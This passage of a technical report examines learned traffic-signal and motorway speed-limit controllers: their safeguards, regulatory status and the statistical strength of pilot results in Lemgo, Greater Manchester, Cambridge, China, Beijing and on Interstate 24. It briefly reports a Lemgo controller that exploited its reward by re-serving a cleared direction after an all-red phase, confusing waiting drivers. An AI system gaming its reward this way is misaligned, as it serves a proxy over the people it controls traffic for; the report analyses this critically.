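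The Lemgo controller could not have started open-loop testing with the junction's existing sensors, which don't measure all the queues and waiting times it needs. Müller and colleagues concluded that the junction would need extra cameras or radar. The open-loop test would be the first time the policy ran on real readings from those added sensors.

Operators can notice problems that the reward misses. *Safe and Psychologically Pleasant Traffic Signal Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Sabatelli, 2022) describes one found while training controllers for Lemgo. When the west–east traffic had cleared, the controller turned all the lights red to switch to north–south. The junction has to stay red for more than six seconds, and if enough new vehicles arrived from west and east in that time, the controller gave them green again. This may have earned the highest reward, but drivers waiting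 north and south would reasonably think the signal was broken.

Chen and colleagues stress that engineers must be able to audit and adjust a learned controller. To help with this, they describe training a decision tree to copy the controller's policy, which an engineer can then read as a series of questions about the traffic. The tree only approximates the policy and may leave out an occasional important decision. Testing whether operators can quickly take back control is more useful than testing whether they accept the controller, since their acceptance doesn't show that it reduces delay.

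### From a few junctions to many

Closed-loop operation is the first stage in which real queues and drivers respond to the policy. (US engineers also use "closed-loop system" for a common arrangement in which a control centre, field masters and local controllers share signal control, whether or not the system uses learning.) A sensible first site has room for a longer queue and engineers on duty during the trial hours. The effect on delay is hard to measure because traffic also changes from week to week.

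A short trial is unlikely to reveal rare faults. Two hours each weekday for four weeks is 40 hours of operation. If a serious fault occurs on average once in 1,000 hours, the chance of seeing it in that time is only 4%. Forty hours without a serious fault are therefore a better reason to extend the trial than to enlarge it.

Expanding the pilot to other sites shows whether the result depended on the original site. Chen and colleagues note that junctions in the same network can have different detectors and that some have outdated controllers. Each junction also has its own geometry, and so its own clearance times. Each new site therefore needs at least its own hardware and open-loop tests, even if the policy is the same.

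### Safeguards from the hardware upwards

The lowest-level safeguard is the conflict monitor, which US engineers also call a malfunction management unit. This separate device in the cabinet checks the power to the lamps and switches the junction to flashing lights if two conflicting greens come on together. It does this regardless of the policy's output, so it also protects against wiring faults and errors in the cabinet controller.

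The cabinet controller then enforces minimum times. Each green must last long enough for drivers to react and for pedestrians to cross. Two conflicting greens must be separated by a gap that depends on the speed limit, the type of road user and the size of the junction. Suppose the last driver may cross the stop line 3 seconds after the green ends and needs 4 more seconds to clear the point where the paths meet, while the first driver from the other road takes 2 seconds to reach that point. The gap must then be at least 3 + 4 − 2 = 5 seconds.

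The next layer is the list of permitted phase changes, which software can enforce in two ways. Action masking removes the forbidden choices before the policy picks one, while a safety guard checks the policy's choice and corrects it if necessary. The speed-limit controller on Interstate 24 uses both methods.

### How Lemgo keeps the policy to lawful phases

LemgoRL, Müller and colleagues' simulation of the Lemgo junction, includes pedestrians, cyclists, lorries and buses as well as cars. It has the same eight phases as the real junction. Phase 3 gives vehicles from the west and east a green light, and phase 2 also lets pedestrians cross alongside them. Phase 7 gives a green light to vehicles from the north and south. In phase 1, all the lights are red.

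The policy selects a phase every second, and a signal logic unit determines whether to allow it. Traffic engineers wrote the unit in LISA, commercial software that can also run real signals. Phase 2, for example, must last at least ten seconds for pedestrians, so if the policy selects phase 3 after six seconds, the unit stays in phase 2. If the policy later selects phase 7 during phase 3, the unit first inserts the all-red phase so that vehicles can leave the middle of the junction. On the street, the unit would run in the signal cabinet and the policy on a separate computer.

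Müller and Sabatelli moved the rules into the policy. They drew the phases as points and the permitted changes as arrows, each with conditions on how long the current and earlier phases have lasted. At each step, phase i gets a mask value mᵢ of 1 if the rules allow it next and 0 if they don't. In the usual form of masking, the probability of choosing phase i becomes

mᵢ · π(i|s) / Σ mⱼ · π(j|s)

where the sum covers all the phases. Suppose that in phase 3 the policy gives phase 7 a probability of 50%, staying in phase 3 30% and the all-red phase 20%. Going straight to phase 7 is forbidden, so its probability drops to zero and the other two rise to 60% and 40%.

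The study compared three versions, with five trained controllers each. One had the separate check, one had the mask, and one had a mask that also ruled out irritating sequences such as the return to green described above. Müller and Sabatelli summarise the best three controllers of each version, but the table averages all five because an agency that trains a controller once could end up with any of them. The waits in the table are the longest wait in each lane or at each crossing, averaged over the junction.

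| Version | Queue length | Vehicle wait | Pedestrian wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate check | 63 metres | 66 seconds | 14 seconds |
| Mask for safety | 52 metres | 54 seconds | 18 seconds |
| Mask for safety and driver stress | 54 metres | 60 seconds | 14 seconds |

Masking also made training more reliable. Two of the five controllers with the separate check stopped improving while their performance was still poor, and none of the masked ones did. With masking, no training time goes to requests that the junction would reject.

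Müller and Sabatelli conclude that a masked policy no longer needs the separate check. That is reasonable in a simulator, but on the street a software fault could disable the policy and its mask together, so it seems safer to keep an independent check in the cabinet as well. Someone also has to check the rules themselves. In the 2021 paper, for example, the table of phases has pedestrians crossing with the north–south traffic in phase 6, but the text puts them in phase 7.

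### Lawful signals can still cause long queues

None of these rules limits delay. Suppose a side street gets 10 seconds of green in every 120-second cycle, and one vehicle can leave every two seconds, so five get through per cycle. If six arrive each cycle, the queue grows by 30 vehicles an hour. At 7.5 metres per vehicle, the queue is 225 metres long after an hour and may block the next junction, even though every green and clearance time followed the rules.

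The Lemgo tests show the same thing. All five controllers followed the same safety rules, but the two that got stuck had average queues of about 75 metres, compared with 55 for the other three. In the 2021 study, vehicles waited 167 seconds on average and pedestrians 125 under a controller with random green times. They waited 96 and 16 seconds when the junction's rush-hour timings ran as a fixed sequence, and 38 and 2 seconds under the learned controller. All three ran in the environment that enforces the safety rules.

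Even the masked controllers shortened waits for vehicles partly by making pedestrians wait longer. The reward weighted each second of vehicle waiting four times as heavily as a second of pedestrian waiting, and no safety rule requires a different balance.

An agency can add a guard against long queues, such as a detector at the far end of the side street that forces a longer green once vehicles have stood on it for 30 seconds. This would help in the example, where the main road may have green time to spare. If more traffic arrives than the whole junction can handle, the guard only changes which road has the queue.

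### When a sensor or a link fails

A learned controller can't always distinguish a failed detector from an empty lane, and the remedies in *Sim2Signal* didn't help with this fault. A simple check outside the policy may work better. For a lane that normally carries 120 vehicles an hour, the signal could return to its previous plan after five minutes with no detections. If vehicles arrive at random, the chance that none will pass in a given five minutes is about 1 in 22,000. A closed road would sometimes trigger the check too, but the old plan would do little harm there.

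A reading can also freeze at its last value, so the cabinet needs to check how old each reading is. Chen and colleagues describe how SURTRAC, an adaptive system already in service, handles a milder fault, underestimated queues, by comparing the counts at two detectors in the same lane. Its developers worried less about overestimates, which only give the signal some spare time.

The old plan has to be stored in the cabinet, because a broken link may cut the signal off from any central computer. In the 2026 testbed, the cabinet controller has no timing plan of its own, and only the testbed's program requests green lights. The testbed stops sending commands if the cabinet controller fails to reply five times in a row, if a phase change takes more than 10 seconds or if the simulator repeatedly falls behind real time. A person or another program then has to trigger a recovery. On a street, the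 signal might stay in one phase after such a stop.

In a safer arrangement, the cabinet controller would return to its stored plan if it received no valid command for a few seconds. Engineers should test this at the hardware stage by unplugging the cable at different points in the cycle. The controller must also keep to minimum green and clearance times as it switches back, whatever phase the policy had reached.

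### When a signal controller counts as high-risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on high-risk systems, which include AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples linked to its draft guidelines, classifies a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as high-risk. It excludes a system that analyses traffic flow without directly triggering changes. By these examples, a controller would probably not be high-risk in an open-loop test, but would be once it ran the lights.

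The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since narrowed the definition. A component now counts as a safety component if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. AI used only for non-safety aspects of tasks such as optimising performance doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

A conflict monitor stops a failed policy from producing clashing greens, but it doesn't prevent gridlock or obstructed ambulances. The European Commission lists both among the dangers of a malfunction in a similar system that gives some road users priority. These examples suggest that a policy behind a conflict monitor does more than optimise traffic, though a developer could argue otherwise.

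The Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk road-traffic systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These duties include risk management, technical documentation and the quality of training data. Data quality matters particularly for a controller that learns from old logs with missing rewards or unexplained overrides. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, the new exclusion for performance optimisation applies only from 2 August 2028, eight months after the duties begin.

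Systems in service before the duties apply get a grace period, which ends early if their design changes significantly. Cities that plan to retrain a controller regularly will need to know whether retraining counts as a significant design change.

Article 60 of the Act lets a developer test a high-risk system in real conditions before it goes into service, alone or with a future user such as a city. The developer needs a real-world testing plan and must meet the article's other conditions. The postponement doesn't apply to this article. A developer can also test within a regulatory sandbox, a time-limited trial under a plan agreed with the authorities. Each member state must have at least one sandbox operating by 2 August 2027.

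### Rules for signals and signs in the US

The main US federal rules cover the devices on the road, regardless of what chooses their settings. The *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* sets national standards for signs, signals and road markings. For signals, it covers when a junction needs one, what each light means and where it goes. A learned controller that only chooses among existing phases leaves most of this unchanged. A controller that sets speed limits still has to display them on signs that meet the standard.

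The manual leaves much of the timing to engineers. Chen and colleagues note that the lengths of the yellow and all-red periods are a matter of "engineering judgement", and that states can add their own requirements. A review of 15 states found recommendations on these periods, on minimum greens and on when to serve turning traffic. SURTRAC takes such limits as inputs, so engineers can set them separately from the program that optimises the timings. A learned controller would also need to take them as inputs if it were used in another state, and it would have to go back to the simulator first if the new limits differed much from those in its training.

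## What have pilots of learned traffic signals shown, and how sure are the results?

Learned controllers have run real traffic lights in Britain, Germany and China since 2020. Their developers have reported travel times up to 30% shorter. In Cambridge, where the new controller was compared with a recalibrated conventional system, the reported gain was 1%. Many of these pilots lasted only days or weeks, which is often too short to tell whether an improvement came from the controller or from lighter traffic.

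### Separating the controller's effect from other changes

A before-and-after comparison is the easiest design. The city measures travel times under the old controller, switches to the new one and measures again. If it measures in June and then in August, the school holidays will shorten most journeys whichever controller is running. Roadworks or a new housing estate can make the new controller look worse than it is.

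The choice of junction can cause another error, regression to the mean. Cities tend to pick a junction that has recently performed badly, and part of that is usually bad luck that won't recur. Suppose a city has 20 junctions whose monthly travel times vary randomly around their normal levels, with a standard deviation of 4%. On average, the worst of the 20 will be about 7.5% above its normal level. If the city installs a new controller there, travel times will probably fall by about 7% the next month even if the controller has no effect.

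Comparing the pilot junction with a similar one that keeps its old controller helps separate the new controller's effect from seasonal changes in traffic. If journey times fall by 12% from June to August at the pilot junction and by 8% at the comparison junction, the new controller accounts for about 4 percentage points of the reduction. The two junctions should be about equally congested at the start, so that regression to the mean doesn't affect only one of them. The comparison junction also has to be far enough away that the new controller doesn't change its traffic.

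Some traffic may move to nearby roads. If drivers on a side street wait so long that some cut through a residential area instead, the average delay at the junction may fall because those drivers no longer use it. A pilot therefore needs traffic counts on the surrounding roads too.

Alternating between the old and new controllers avoids most of these problems, because both run at the same junction in the same season. If the city switches controllers every weekday, each one runs on each day from Monday to Friday once a fortnight. Queues clear overnight, so one day's control hardly affects the next. But few drivers change their routes from one day to the next, so alternation can't show where traffic would go if the new controller stayed.

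### How many days a pilot needs

Travel times vary from day to day under any controller, and a pilot needs enough days for this variation to average out. The usual formula for the number of independent days under each controller is

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · (σ / δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation of daily travel time and δ is the real change. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a change of that size.

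If σ is 10% and δ is 5%, n is 2 × 7.84 × 4, or about 63 days under each controller. If only weekdays are used, the whole pilot takes about 25 weeks. Detecting a 10% change takes about 16 days under each controller, but detecting a 1% change takes about 1,570 days under each, or six years of weekdays.

Traffic on neighbouring days is correlated, because a spell of rain or a set of roadworks affects several days in a row. If this correlation is 0.3, a pilot that runs one controller for a long block and then the other needs about 117 days of each to detect a 5% change. Alternating the controllers daily largely cancels out the shared conditions, so about 34 days of each are enough.

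Using more junctions also helps. Suppose 20 junctions alternate daily, with half of them on each controller at any time. Citywide weather then affects both controllers and cancels out of the comparison. If the remaining variation is still 10% and is independent between junctions, the pilot could detect a 1% change with about 79 days of each controller.

The table lists the main pilots. Most of the figures come from the developer or vendor, and none has a published margin of error.

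| Pilot | How the controller learned | Junctions | Compared with | Reported change | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salford, 2021 | Simulator | 1 | Existing control | Journey time −23% | Vendor |
| Cambridge, 2021–22 | Simulator | Robin Hood junction and Hills Road area | Existing methods, including recalibrated MOVA | Journey time −1% | Vendor |
| Lemgo, 2022 | Simulator | 1 | Conventional control, nine matched periods | Travel time −10% | Developer |
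| Salford, published 2023 | Simulator | 2 junctions and a crossing | SCOOT, same weekdays | Journey time −13% at the junctions, −5% and −6% at the crossing | Vendor and partners |
| Unnamed Chinese city, published 2025 | Expert-approved choices, then simulator | 10 | Manual control, alternate weeks | Average queue −9% | Developers |
| Beijing (Haidian), 2026 | Not disclosed | 13 | Not stated | Speed +21% | Newspaper |
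| Beijing (Chaoyang), 2026 | Not disclosed | 29 | Not stated | Stops on a round trip down from 18–19 to 7–8 | News site |

### Nine comparisons in Lemgo

The research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-INA moved its controller from the LemgoRL simulator to the real junction in Lemgo. Müller and Sabatelli based the simulator's traffic on measurements from an afternoon rush hour. The institute had planned to control ten signals along one road, but upgrading the equipment took so much work that the project controlled only one, according to Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's *Zukunft der Ampel wird weiter erforscht* (2022). The project ran for 30 months and received about €1.2 million in federal funding.

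The institute reported that vehicles' travel times fell by about 10%. According to Müller (2024) in *KI zur Steuerung von Lichtsignalanlagen*, this is the average of nine comparisons with the conventional controller, each lasting one to several hours. The team chose periods with very similar traffic volumes, at medium and high demand. This removes much of the seasonal effect, but two hours with the same volume can still differ in weather or in how many drivers turn left.

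Müller does not report how much the nine results varied. If their standard deviation were 10 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 18%. With a standard deviation of 15 points, the interval would include zero.

The team measured travel times with cameras at the junction, which miss vehicles queuing further back. To cover those vehicles, Müller also used a separate source, Google's data from moving vehicles for 300 metres in each direction. He again found shorter travel times, though he gives no figure. The reported emissions cuts of 10% to 20% come only from simulation.

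Müller calls Lemgo the first place in the world where reinforcement learning controlled real signals. That is doubtful, because the British company VivaCity says its first junction went live in Greater Manchester in early 2020. Fraunhofer has since begun a follow-on project to test learned control on several linked junctions (Fraunhofer IOSB-INA, *Project KISLEK*).

### From 30% in Manchester to 1% in Cambridge

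VivaCity makes camera sensors that count and classify road users. It trains its controller in a simulator calibrated with past data from these sensors, then runs it on live data. By September 2020 the controller was operating three neighbouring junctions in Salford. VivaCity reported in Highways News' *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals* that a single policy had since run five junctions together. Early results showed journey times 30% shorter on key routes.

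The best-known figure from these trials is lower. VivaCity (2022) reported a 23% reduction at one junction, from an average of 55 seconds over 103,525 journeys under the existing system to 43 seconds over 57,660 journeys under its own (the rounded averages give 22%). The large number of journeys makes the result look very precise. If journeys were independent and varied with a standard deviation of 30 seconds, the standard error of the difference would be only 0.16 seconds.

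But journeys on the same day share the same weather, roadworks and crashes, so they are not independent. If the journeys came from ten days under each controller, and the daily averages varied by 10%, the standard error would be about 2.5 seconds. A 12-second difference would still be very unlikely to be due to chance. However, VivaCity does not give the number of days, and chance is only one possible source of error. The company had been running alternating tests from 7am to 7pm at a junction in Manchester, which is a sound design if the 23% came from such a test.

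VivaCity, Weaver Labs and TfGM's *Smart Junctions 5G* (2023) describes the measurements in more detail. Transport for Greater Manchester (TfGM) is the regional transport authority, and Weaver Labs supplied a private 5G network for the sensors. The partners matched encoded number plates between cameras upstream of the usual queues and cameras beyond the junction exits. They used the same filter for both controllers to remove vehicles that seemed to have stopped or detoured, and compared only the same days of the week.

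With a learned controller, journeys through two junctions 150 metres apart took 13% less time than under SCOOT, the adaptive system already in use. Measuring the junctions together was sensible because a controller that clears one quickly may only move the queue to the next. The learned controller ran on a Wednesday, Thursday and Friday, apparently in a single week. If journey times varied by 10% from day to day, three days of data would give a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way.

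The evidence from a nearby pedestrian crossing is much weaker. The controller seems to have run there on one Friday over the public 4G network, when travel times were 5% shorter, and on one Wednesday over 5G, when they were 6% shorter. If daily travel times varied by 10%, a single Friday would differ by chance from the average of five others by at least 5% about two times in three. Even if they varied by only 5%, this would happen about one time in three.

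The comparison of the two networks also suggests that chance affected the results. During the 5G week, the sensors at the crossing had an acceptable connection only 61% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the 4G sensors at the other junctions. When a sensor loses its connection, the controller effectively can't detect vehicles or pedestrians there. Yet journeys were 3% shorter on the 5G day than on the 4G day. The partners suggest that the 5G connection was faster at peak times when it worked, but warn that the sample is small.

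These gains may come more from comparison with a poorly calibrated system than from the learned controller. VivaCity itself says that SCOOT's performance often degrades by up to 30% over time because recalibration is expensive. Replacing an outdated SCOOT setup could therefore shorten journeys by 20% even if recalibrating it would have worked just as well.

The Cambridge trial was a stricter test. Greater Cambridge Partnership's *Smart Signals Pilot* (2021) describes a planned 12-month trial at one junction under MOVA, a British system that adjusts a single junction's timings to its traffic, and in an area under SCOOT. According to Connecting Cambridgeshire, journey times under VivaCity's controller were similar to those under a recalibrated MOVA. VivaCity reports a 1% gain but doesn't specify which of the older methods it is measured against. Another VivaCity account mentions an independent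 evaluation against MOVA, but the findings it lists are about the sensors.

VivaCity, Weaver Labs and TfGM estimate that even 1% shorter journeys at one junction would save road users £45,000 a year. But a pilot at that junction would need years to detect so small a change, so the case for buying a learned controller would have to rest on trials across many junctions or on other benefits.

### A language model that plans the next day's signals

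Traffic-R1 is a language model with 3 billion parameters, small by current standards, that chooses signal phases and explains its choices in words. In *Traffic-R1*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) call the first stage of the model's training "offline" reinforcement learning. They collected 3,000 traffic situations. For each one, a model proposed a phase, the SUMO simulator checked it, and two experts from a group of eleven approved or replaced it.

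During training, the model writes several answers to each situation. An answer earns a reward if it follows the required format and names the approved phase. The program then compares each reward with the average for that situation. If eight answers all follow the format but only two name the approved phase, those two get a positive score and the other six get a negative one. The model then shifts towards answers like those two.

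This stage is closer to behavior cloning than to offline reinforcement learning on operating records, because the reward measures agreement with an expert rather than delay, and the data don't include what the traffic did next. The second stage is trial and error in the CityFlow simulator, on a grid of 16 junctions.

Zou and colleagues tested Traffic-R1 at ten junctions in the commercial centre of a large, unnamed Chinese city. For six weeks, they alternated each week between Traffic-R1 and manual control by operators, and measured queues on weekdays from 16:00 to 19:30. The average queue fell from 34.5 to 31.3, or 9.3%, and the maximum queue fell by 4.4%. Operators' daily work fell from more than two hours to about half an hour.

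Alternating between controllers makes the Traffic-R1 pilot one of the better designed pilots, but it ran each controller for only three weeks, or at most 15 evenings. Queues near capacity can vary a lot. If the average queue varied by 20% from evening to evening, the margin of error on the difference between the controllers would be about 15 percentage points. Even if Traffic-R1 had the three best weeks of the six, that would happen by chance 1 time in 20.

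Traffic-R1 also worked differently on the street than in simulation. In simulation, the model picks a phase every 20 seconds. For routine traffic in the city, a separate program forecasts the next day's flows from 30 days of data, Traffic-R1 drafts a timing plan from the forecast, and traffic staff review the plan before use. The model adjusts signals in real time only during incidents, under supervision. The test therefore compared the combination of forecast, model and human review with manual control, and it gives little evidence of how well the model would run a junction by itself.

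Supervising Traffic-R1 seems wise, because in a test on 200 written descriptions of incidents, it chose the traffic managers' response 85% of the time, while the much larger model DeepSeek-R1 did so 93% of the time. Zou and colleagues write that Traffic-R1 outperforms all learned controllers trained on the test networks, but in their own figures, one of those controllers, Advanced-CoLight, had shorter travel times in three of five simulations.

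No one seems to have published an account of a live traffic signal whose controller learned by offline reinforcement learning from real operating records, though a company or city may be running one without publishing it. In Lemgo and Greater Manchester, recorded traffic data helped set up the simulator, where the controller then learned by trial and error. The controllers trained offline for Zhuzhou's signals and Chengdu's buses have produced results only in simulation.

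### Large gains in Beijing, with no stated comparison

Beijing has the largest recent rollout. Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026) reported in June that 19 junctions in the Haidian district were using AI to set their signals. At 13 of them, in the Sidaokou area, average speed had risen by about 21% and a congestion index had fallen by about 19%. A 21% increase in speed cuts the time needed to travel the same distance by about 17%.

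The system uses roadside sensors to build a three-dimensional picture of the traffic. A large AI model then analyses flows and queues and can generate about 200 timing plans in 50 seconds. It can also extend a green light by 1 to 15 seconds when a junction is congested. Beijing Daily does not mention reinforcement learning or explain how the model chooses among the plans.

The article also doesn't state when the speeds were measured or what they were compared with. It contrasts the system with signals that keep the same timings 24 hours a day. If the 13 junctions had such timings before, simple actuated control might have achieved part of the gain. A month later, Beijing Daily's *北京红绿灯用上AI大模型！试点区域通行体验明显改善* (2026) described travel in the area as clearly improved but gave no figures. It also covers new parking spaces and redesigned junctions elsewhere in the city. Changes like these could affect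 a before-and-after comparison if any were close to the 13 junctions.

A second system covers 62 junctions in the Chaoyang district, according to People's Daily Online's *「AI交通警察」が管理する北京の道路で信号待ちが大幅減少* (2026). A round trip on Chaoyang Road passes 58 signals. In quiet hours, drivers used to stop at 18 or 19 of them and now stop at 7 or 8. Well-coordinated fixed timings can also produce long runs of green on a quiet road, so this result doesn't show that the AI was necessary. The article does not mention reinforcement learning and gives no rush-hour figures.

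The Beijing results may be real, and they are more interesting than another single-site test because they cover many junctions. But without the dates, the earlier signal timings and a comparison area, nobody outside the project can tell how much of the change the new system caused.

### Pedestrians, cyclists and side streets

Most pilots reported results only for vehicles. In Lemgo, the reward included pedestrians' travel time, but the camera software recognised only cars, lorries, buses and two-wheelers, and the published field results cover only vehicles. Fraunhofer's *Traffic lights controlled using artificial intelligence* describes a separate project, KI4PED, in which the institute studied signals for pedestrians.

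The gap matters most at the Salford crossing, which cuts across a university campus. The published journey times came from number plates, so they cover drivers but not pedestrians. The easiest way to speed up vehicles at a crossing is to make pedestrians wait longer, and the journey times can't rule out that this happened. VivaCity's sensors detect pedestrians and cyclists, so the company could have measured their waits too.

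The Cambridge partnership planned from the start to measure waiting times for cyclists and pedestrians, and journey times for buses, but VivaCity's summary gives no figures for cyclists or buses. VivaCity reports that pedestrians' waiting time fell by 30% when the controller gave them priority. This effect is much larger than the 1% for vehicles and may be the strongest argument for the system. However, VivaCity doesn't say whether both results came from the same period, so drivers may have waited longer while pedestrians had priority.

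Traffic-R1's junctions had a compulsory pedestrian phase in the morning and evening peaks, which guaranteed people a chance to cross. Zou and colleagues did not report pedestrian waiting times or collect drivers' reactions.

The Salford averages include side streets, since the partners matched plates for every permitted movement, but there are no separate figures for them. Average delay can fall even when side-street drivers wait much longer. Suppose 900 drivers an hour on a main road each save 5 seconds, and 100 on a side street each lose 30. The average delay still falls by 1.5 seconds. On Chaoyang Road, the published figure covers only drivers who stay on the main road, so it would be the same even if all their extra green time had been taken from the cross streets.

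## What happened when a learned speed-limit system went live on a US motorway?

On 8 March 2024, a policy trained in a simulator began setting the speed limits on 17 miles of Interstate 24, between Nashville and Murfreesboro in Tennessee. Every 30 seconds it picks a new limit for each of 67 sign gantries, 34 for traffic heading towards Nashville and 33 for traffic heading away. More than 160,000 vehicles a day use the road, and stop-and-go traffic is common in the morning rush hour. A lower limit warns drivers of a queue ahead.

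The policy gives these warnings more reliably than the rule it replaced. Whether it prevents crashes is much less certain, although official summaries report that it does.

### Why the policy came from a simulator

The Tennessee Department of Transportation's *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (2025) explains that the team planned to build its dataset from the motorway's new radar sensors and signs. Supply problems delayed this equipment until June 2023, so the team developed the first algorithms in simulation. The department now recommends waiting for working, validated sensors before developing such a model, or starting with data from another system.

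Sensors that reported on time would have solved only part of the problem. Until the signs went live, drivers on I-24 had no variable limits to respond to. From June 2023 the signs followed a fixed rule that posted a limit close to the current traffic speed. Like any log from a fixed rule, theirs doesn't show how drivers would have responded to other limits in the same traffic.

The system was trained on a simulated seven-mile, four-lane stretch of the westbound carriageway in TransModeler, a simulator of the same type as SUMO. In the first hour, 1,850 vehicles per lane arrived on the motorway, and a queue formed where they met traffic from a busy on-ramp. The flow then halved so that the queue could clear. Eight speed-limit signs stood at half-mile intervals before the merge, and each was a separate agent. Zhang and colleagues assumed that only 5% of drivers would obey the signs, though one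 driver who does can slow several others.

All eight agents shared one policy, and each used only nearby readings, so the team could copy the policy to any number of signs. The team tested it on 34 signs in a simulation of the full 17 miles westbound, with several bottlenecks and different compliance rates. Simulated traffic moved better, and speeds varied less, than under the rule-based controller that first ran on I-24.

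The real motorway differed from the simulator. Zhang and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance to compare readings from ten simulated runs with readings from ten real rush hours. The simulated runs were nearly alike and the real rush hours varied more, but the distance between the two groups was larger than the distances within either. The real sensors also reported every 30 seconds, not every minute as in training. Zhang and colleagues call the policy robust to this mismatch because the safety guards rarely had to correct it. The rarity of corrections shows that the policy kept choosing acceptable limits, but doesn't measure how much of its simulated benefit carried over to the real motorway.

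### From five readings to a speed limit

For each sign, the policy picks a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph from five inputs: the speed and occupancy at the sign's own sensor, the speed and occupancy at the next sensor upstream, and the limit already chosen for the next sign downstream. Occupancy is the share of time that a vehicle is in the sensor's view.

During training, each sign's reward had three weighted parts:

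reward = wₐ · adaptability + wₛ · safety + wₘ · mobility

The adaptability part of the reward penalises a high limit in congested traffic. The safety part favours gradual reductions as drivers approach the end of a queue, and the mobility part favours high limits when traffic allows them. The reward doesn't count crashes, so it relies on the assumption that gradual slowing prevents them.

US rules allow a drop of at most 10 mph from one sign to the next where traffic is slowing. The program therefore starts with the sign furthest downstream and works back against the traffic. At each sign, action masking removes every limit that satisfies

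limit > limit at the next sign downstream + 10

Increases have no such restriction. In the table's invented example, a queue has formed at sign B, and sign A has a permanent maximum of 55 mph.

| Sign, in order of decision | Traffic speed | Choices left by the mask | Policy's choice | Posted limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (furthest downstream) | 58 mph | 30–70 | 70 | 55 |
| B | 22 mph | 30–70 | 30 | 30 |
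| C | 46 mph | 30–40 | 30 | 40 |
| D | 61 mph | 30–50 | 50 | 50 |
| E | 66 mph | 30–60 | 60 | 60 |
| F (furthest upstream) | 68 mph | 30–70 | 70 | 70 |

A driver passes the signs in the opposite order and sees 70, 60, 50, 40 and 30, then 55 after the queue.

Safety guards changed two of these limits. At sign A, the maximum-limit guard reduced 70 to the local maximum, which operators can lower during roadworks. At sign C, the speed-matching guard raised the limit because 30 was too far below the actual traffic speed. This guard rounds the traffic speed up to the next multiple of 10, which gave 50, but the 10 mph rule allowed only 40. It also lowers a choice of 70 in dense traffic, but does not change choices of 40, 50 or 60.

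The control centre required speed matching so that it could easily explain the limits to drivers. This requirement rules out more ambitious uses of the signs, such as slowing traffic well before a jam so that the jam dissolves. The I-24 team's paper *Real-World Deployment and Assessment* (2025) reports that an earlier system, SPECIALIST, tried this on 14 kilometres of Dutch motorway and resolved nearly 80% of the jams when it was active.

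A third guard replaces any single limit that is higher than both its neighbours, such as the 60 in the sequence 30, 60, 50. The team's two papers give different replacements. Zhang and colleagues use the lower neighbour, giving 30, 30, 50, while the 2025 paper uses the higher one, giving 30, 50, 50. The team has released its code, so another agency could check which version it contains.

### Testing and release

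From 1 January 2024 until the launch, the policy ran in an open-loop test on live data while the older rule controlled the signs. The team adjusted the mask and guards when it saw unsuitable behaviour, then tested again.

Each new version of the software passes through up to five environments. Vanderbilt University, which developed the policy, has one for development, one for testing and one that mirrors the live system. The transport department has a demonstration environment and the live one. A new version runs on live data in the testing environment for about a month. The team then connects it to the control centre's software and checks its responses against a list, a stage called user acceptance testing, before letting it control traffic.

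The control centre's software also checks every limit before posting it, independently of the policy and its guards. By December 2024, the team had taken 16 releases through this process.

### How often the policy's choice stood

The system made 34 million decisions in its first six months. The table shows how often the signs displayed the policy's choice without a correction from a guard.

| Direction and time | All signs | Signs with a 70 mph maximum |
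|---|---|---|
| Westbound, all day | 81.3% | 98.4% |
| Westbound, peak | 78.4% | 93.0% |
| Eastbound, all day | 87.4% | 97.6% |
| Eastbound, peak | 84.4% | 86.5% |

Leaving out the signs with lower maximums is reasonable, because the policy doesn't take those maximums into account and chooses 70 mph whenever traffic is light. But the 98% also includes nights and quiet afternoons, when 70 is obviously right. In the eastbound peak, the guards corrected about one decision in seven, mostly to match the traffic speed. This was the highest correction rate for the signs with a 70 mph maximum, perhaps because the team had trained and tested the policy on westbound traffic.

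A masked choice also counts as the policy's own in these figures. The 2025 paper doesn't report how often the mask removed the limit the policy would otherwise have chosen, so the policy's raw output may have broken the rules more often than the table suggests.

CPS-VO's anniversary announcement, *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24*, presents the same figure as a performance claim, listing "98% effectiveness" alongside 70 million decisions. The 98% measures how rarely the guards stepped in, not any effect on traffic. The number of decisions is little evidence of performance either, because 67 signs with a decision every 30 seconds produce about 193,000 a day under any controller.

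### Better warnings, and a flattering way to measure them

The best evidence for the policy comes from 276 cameras that track individual vehicles along about four miles of the road. Researchers can use this data to check whether each sign gave the right warning. A vehicle needs a warning if its speed falls below 30 mph before the next sign, and the warning is correct if the last sign it passed showed 30. A warning is false if the sign showed 30 but the vehicle's speed stayed above 40.

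The team studied seven westbound signs on 15 weekday mornings in June 2024. It used the camera data to simulate a vehicle in each lane every 15 seconds, and tested the older rule open-loop on the same traffic.

| Controller | Sensor data used by controller | Data used for evaluation | Correct warnings | False warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older rule | Radar | Cameras | 74.4% | 1.7% |
| Learned policy | Radar | Cameras | 88.6% | 1.6% |
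| Learned policy | Radar | Radar | 98.0% | 8.0% |
| Learned policy | Cameras, average of all lanes | Cameras | 94.0% | 0.8% |
| Learned policy | Cameras, separate lanes | Cameras | 96.1% | 1.6% |

The learned policy missed 11.4% of the necessary warnings, less than half of the older rule's 25.6%. False warnings stayed at about the same level, so the learned policy didn't achieve this just by showing a limit of 30 more readily. The two overall rates of false warnings may have been swapped, since the older rule's rate is higher overall but not in any of the four lanes. Both controllers faced the same mornings, so weather and demand can't explain the difference in missed warnings. However, traffic was responding to the learned policy's signs, which may have affected the comparison slightly.

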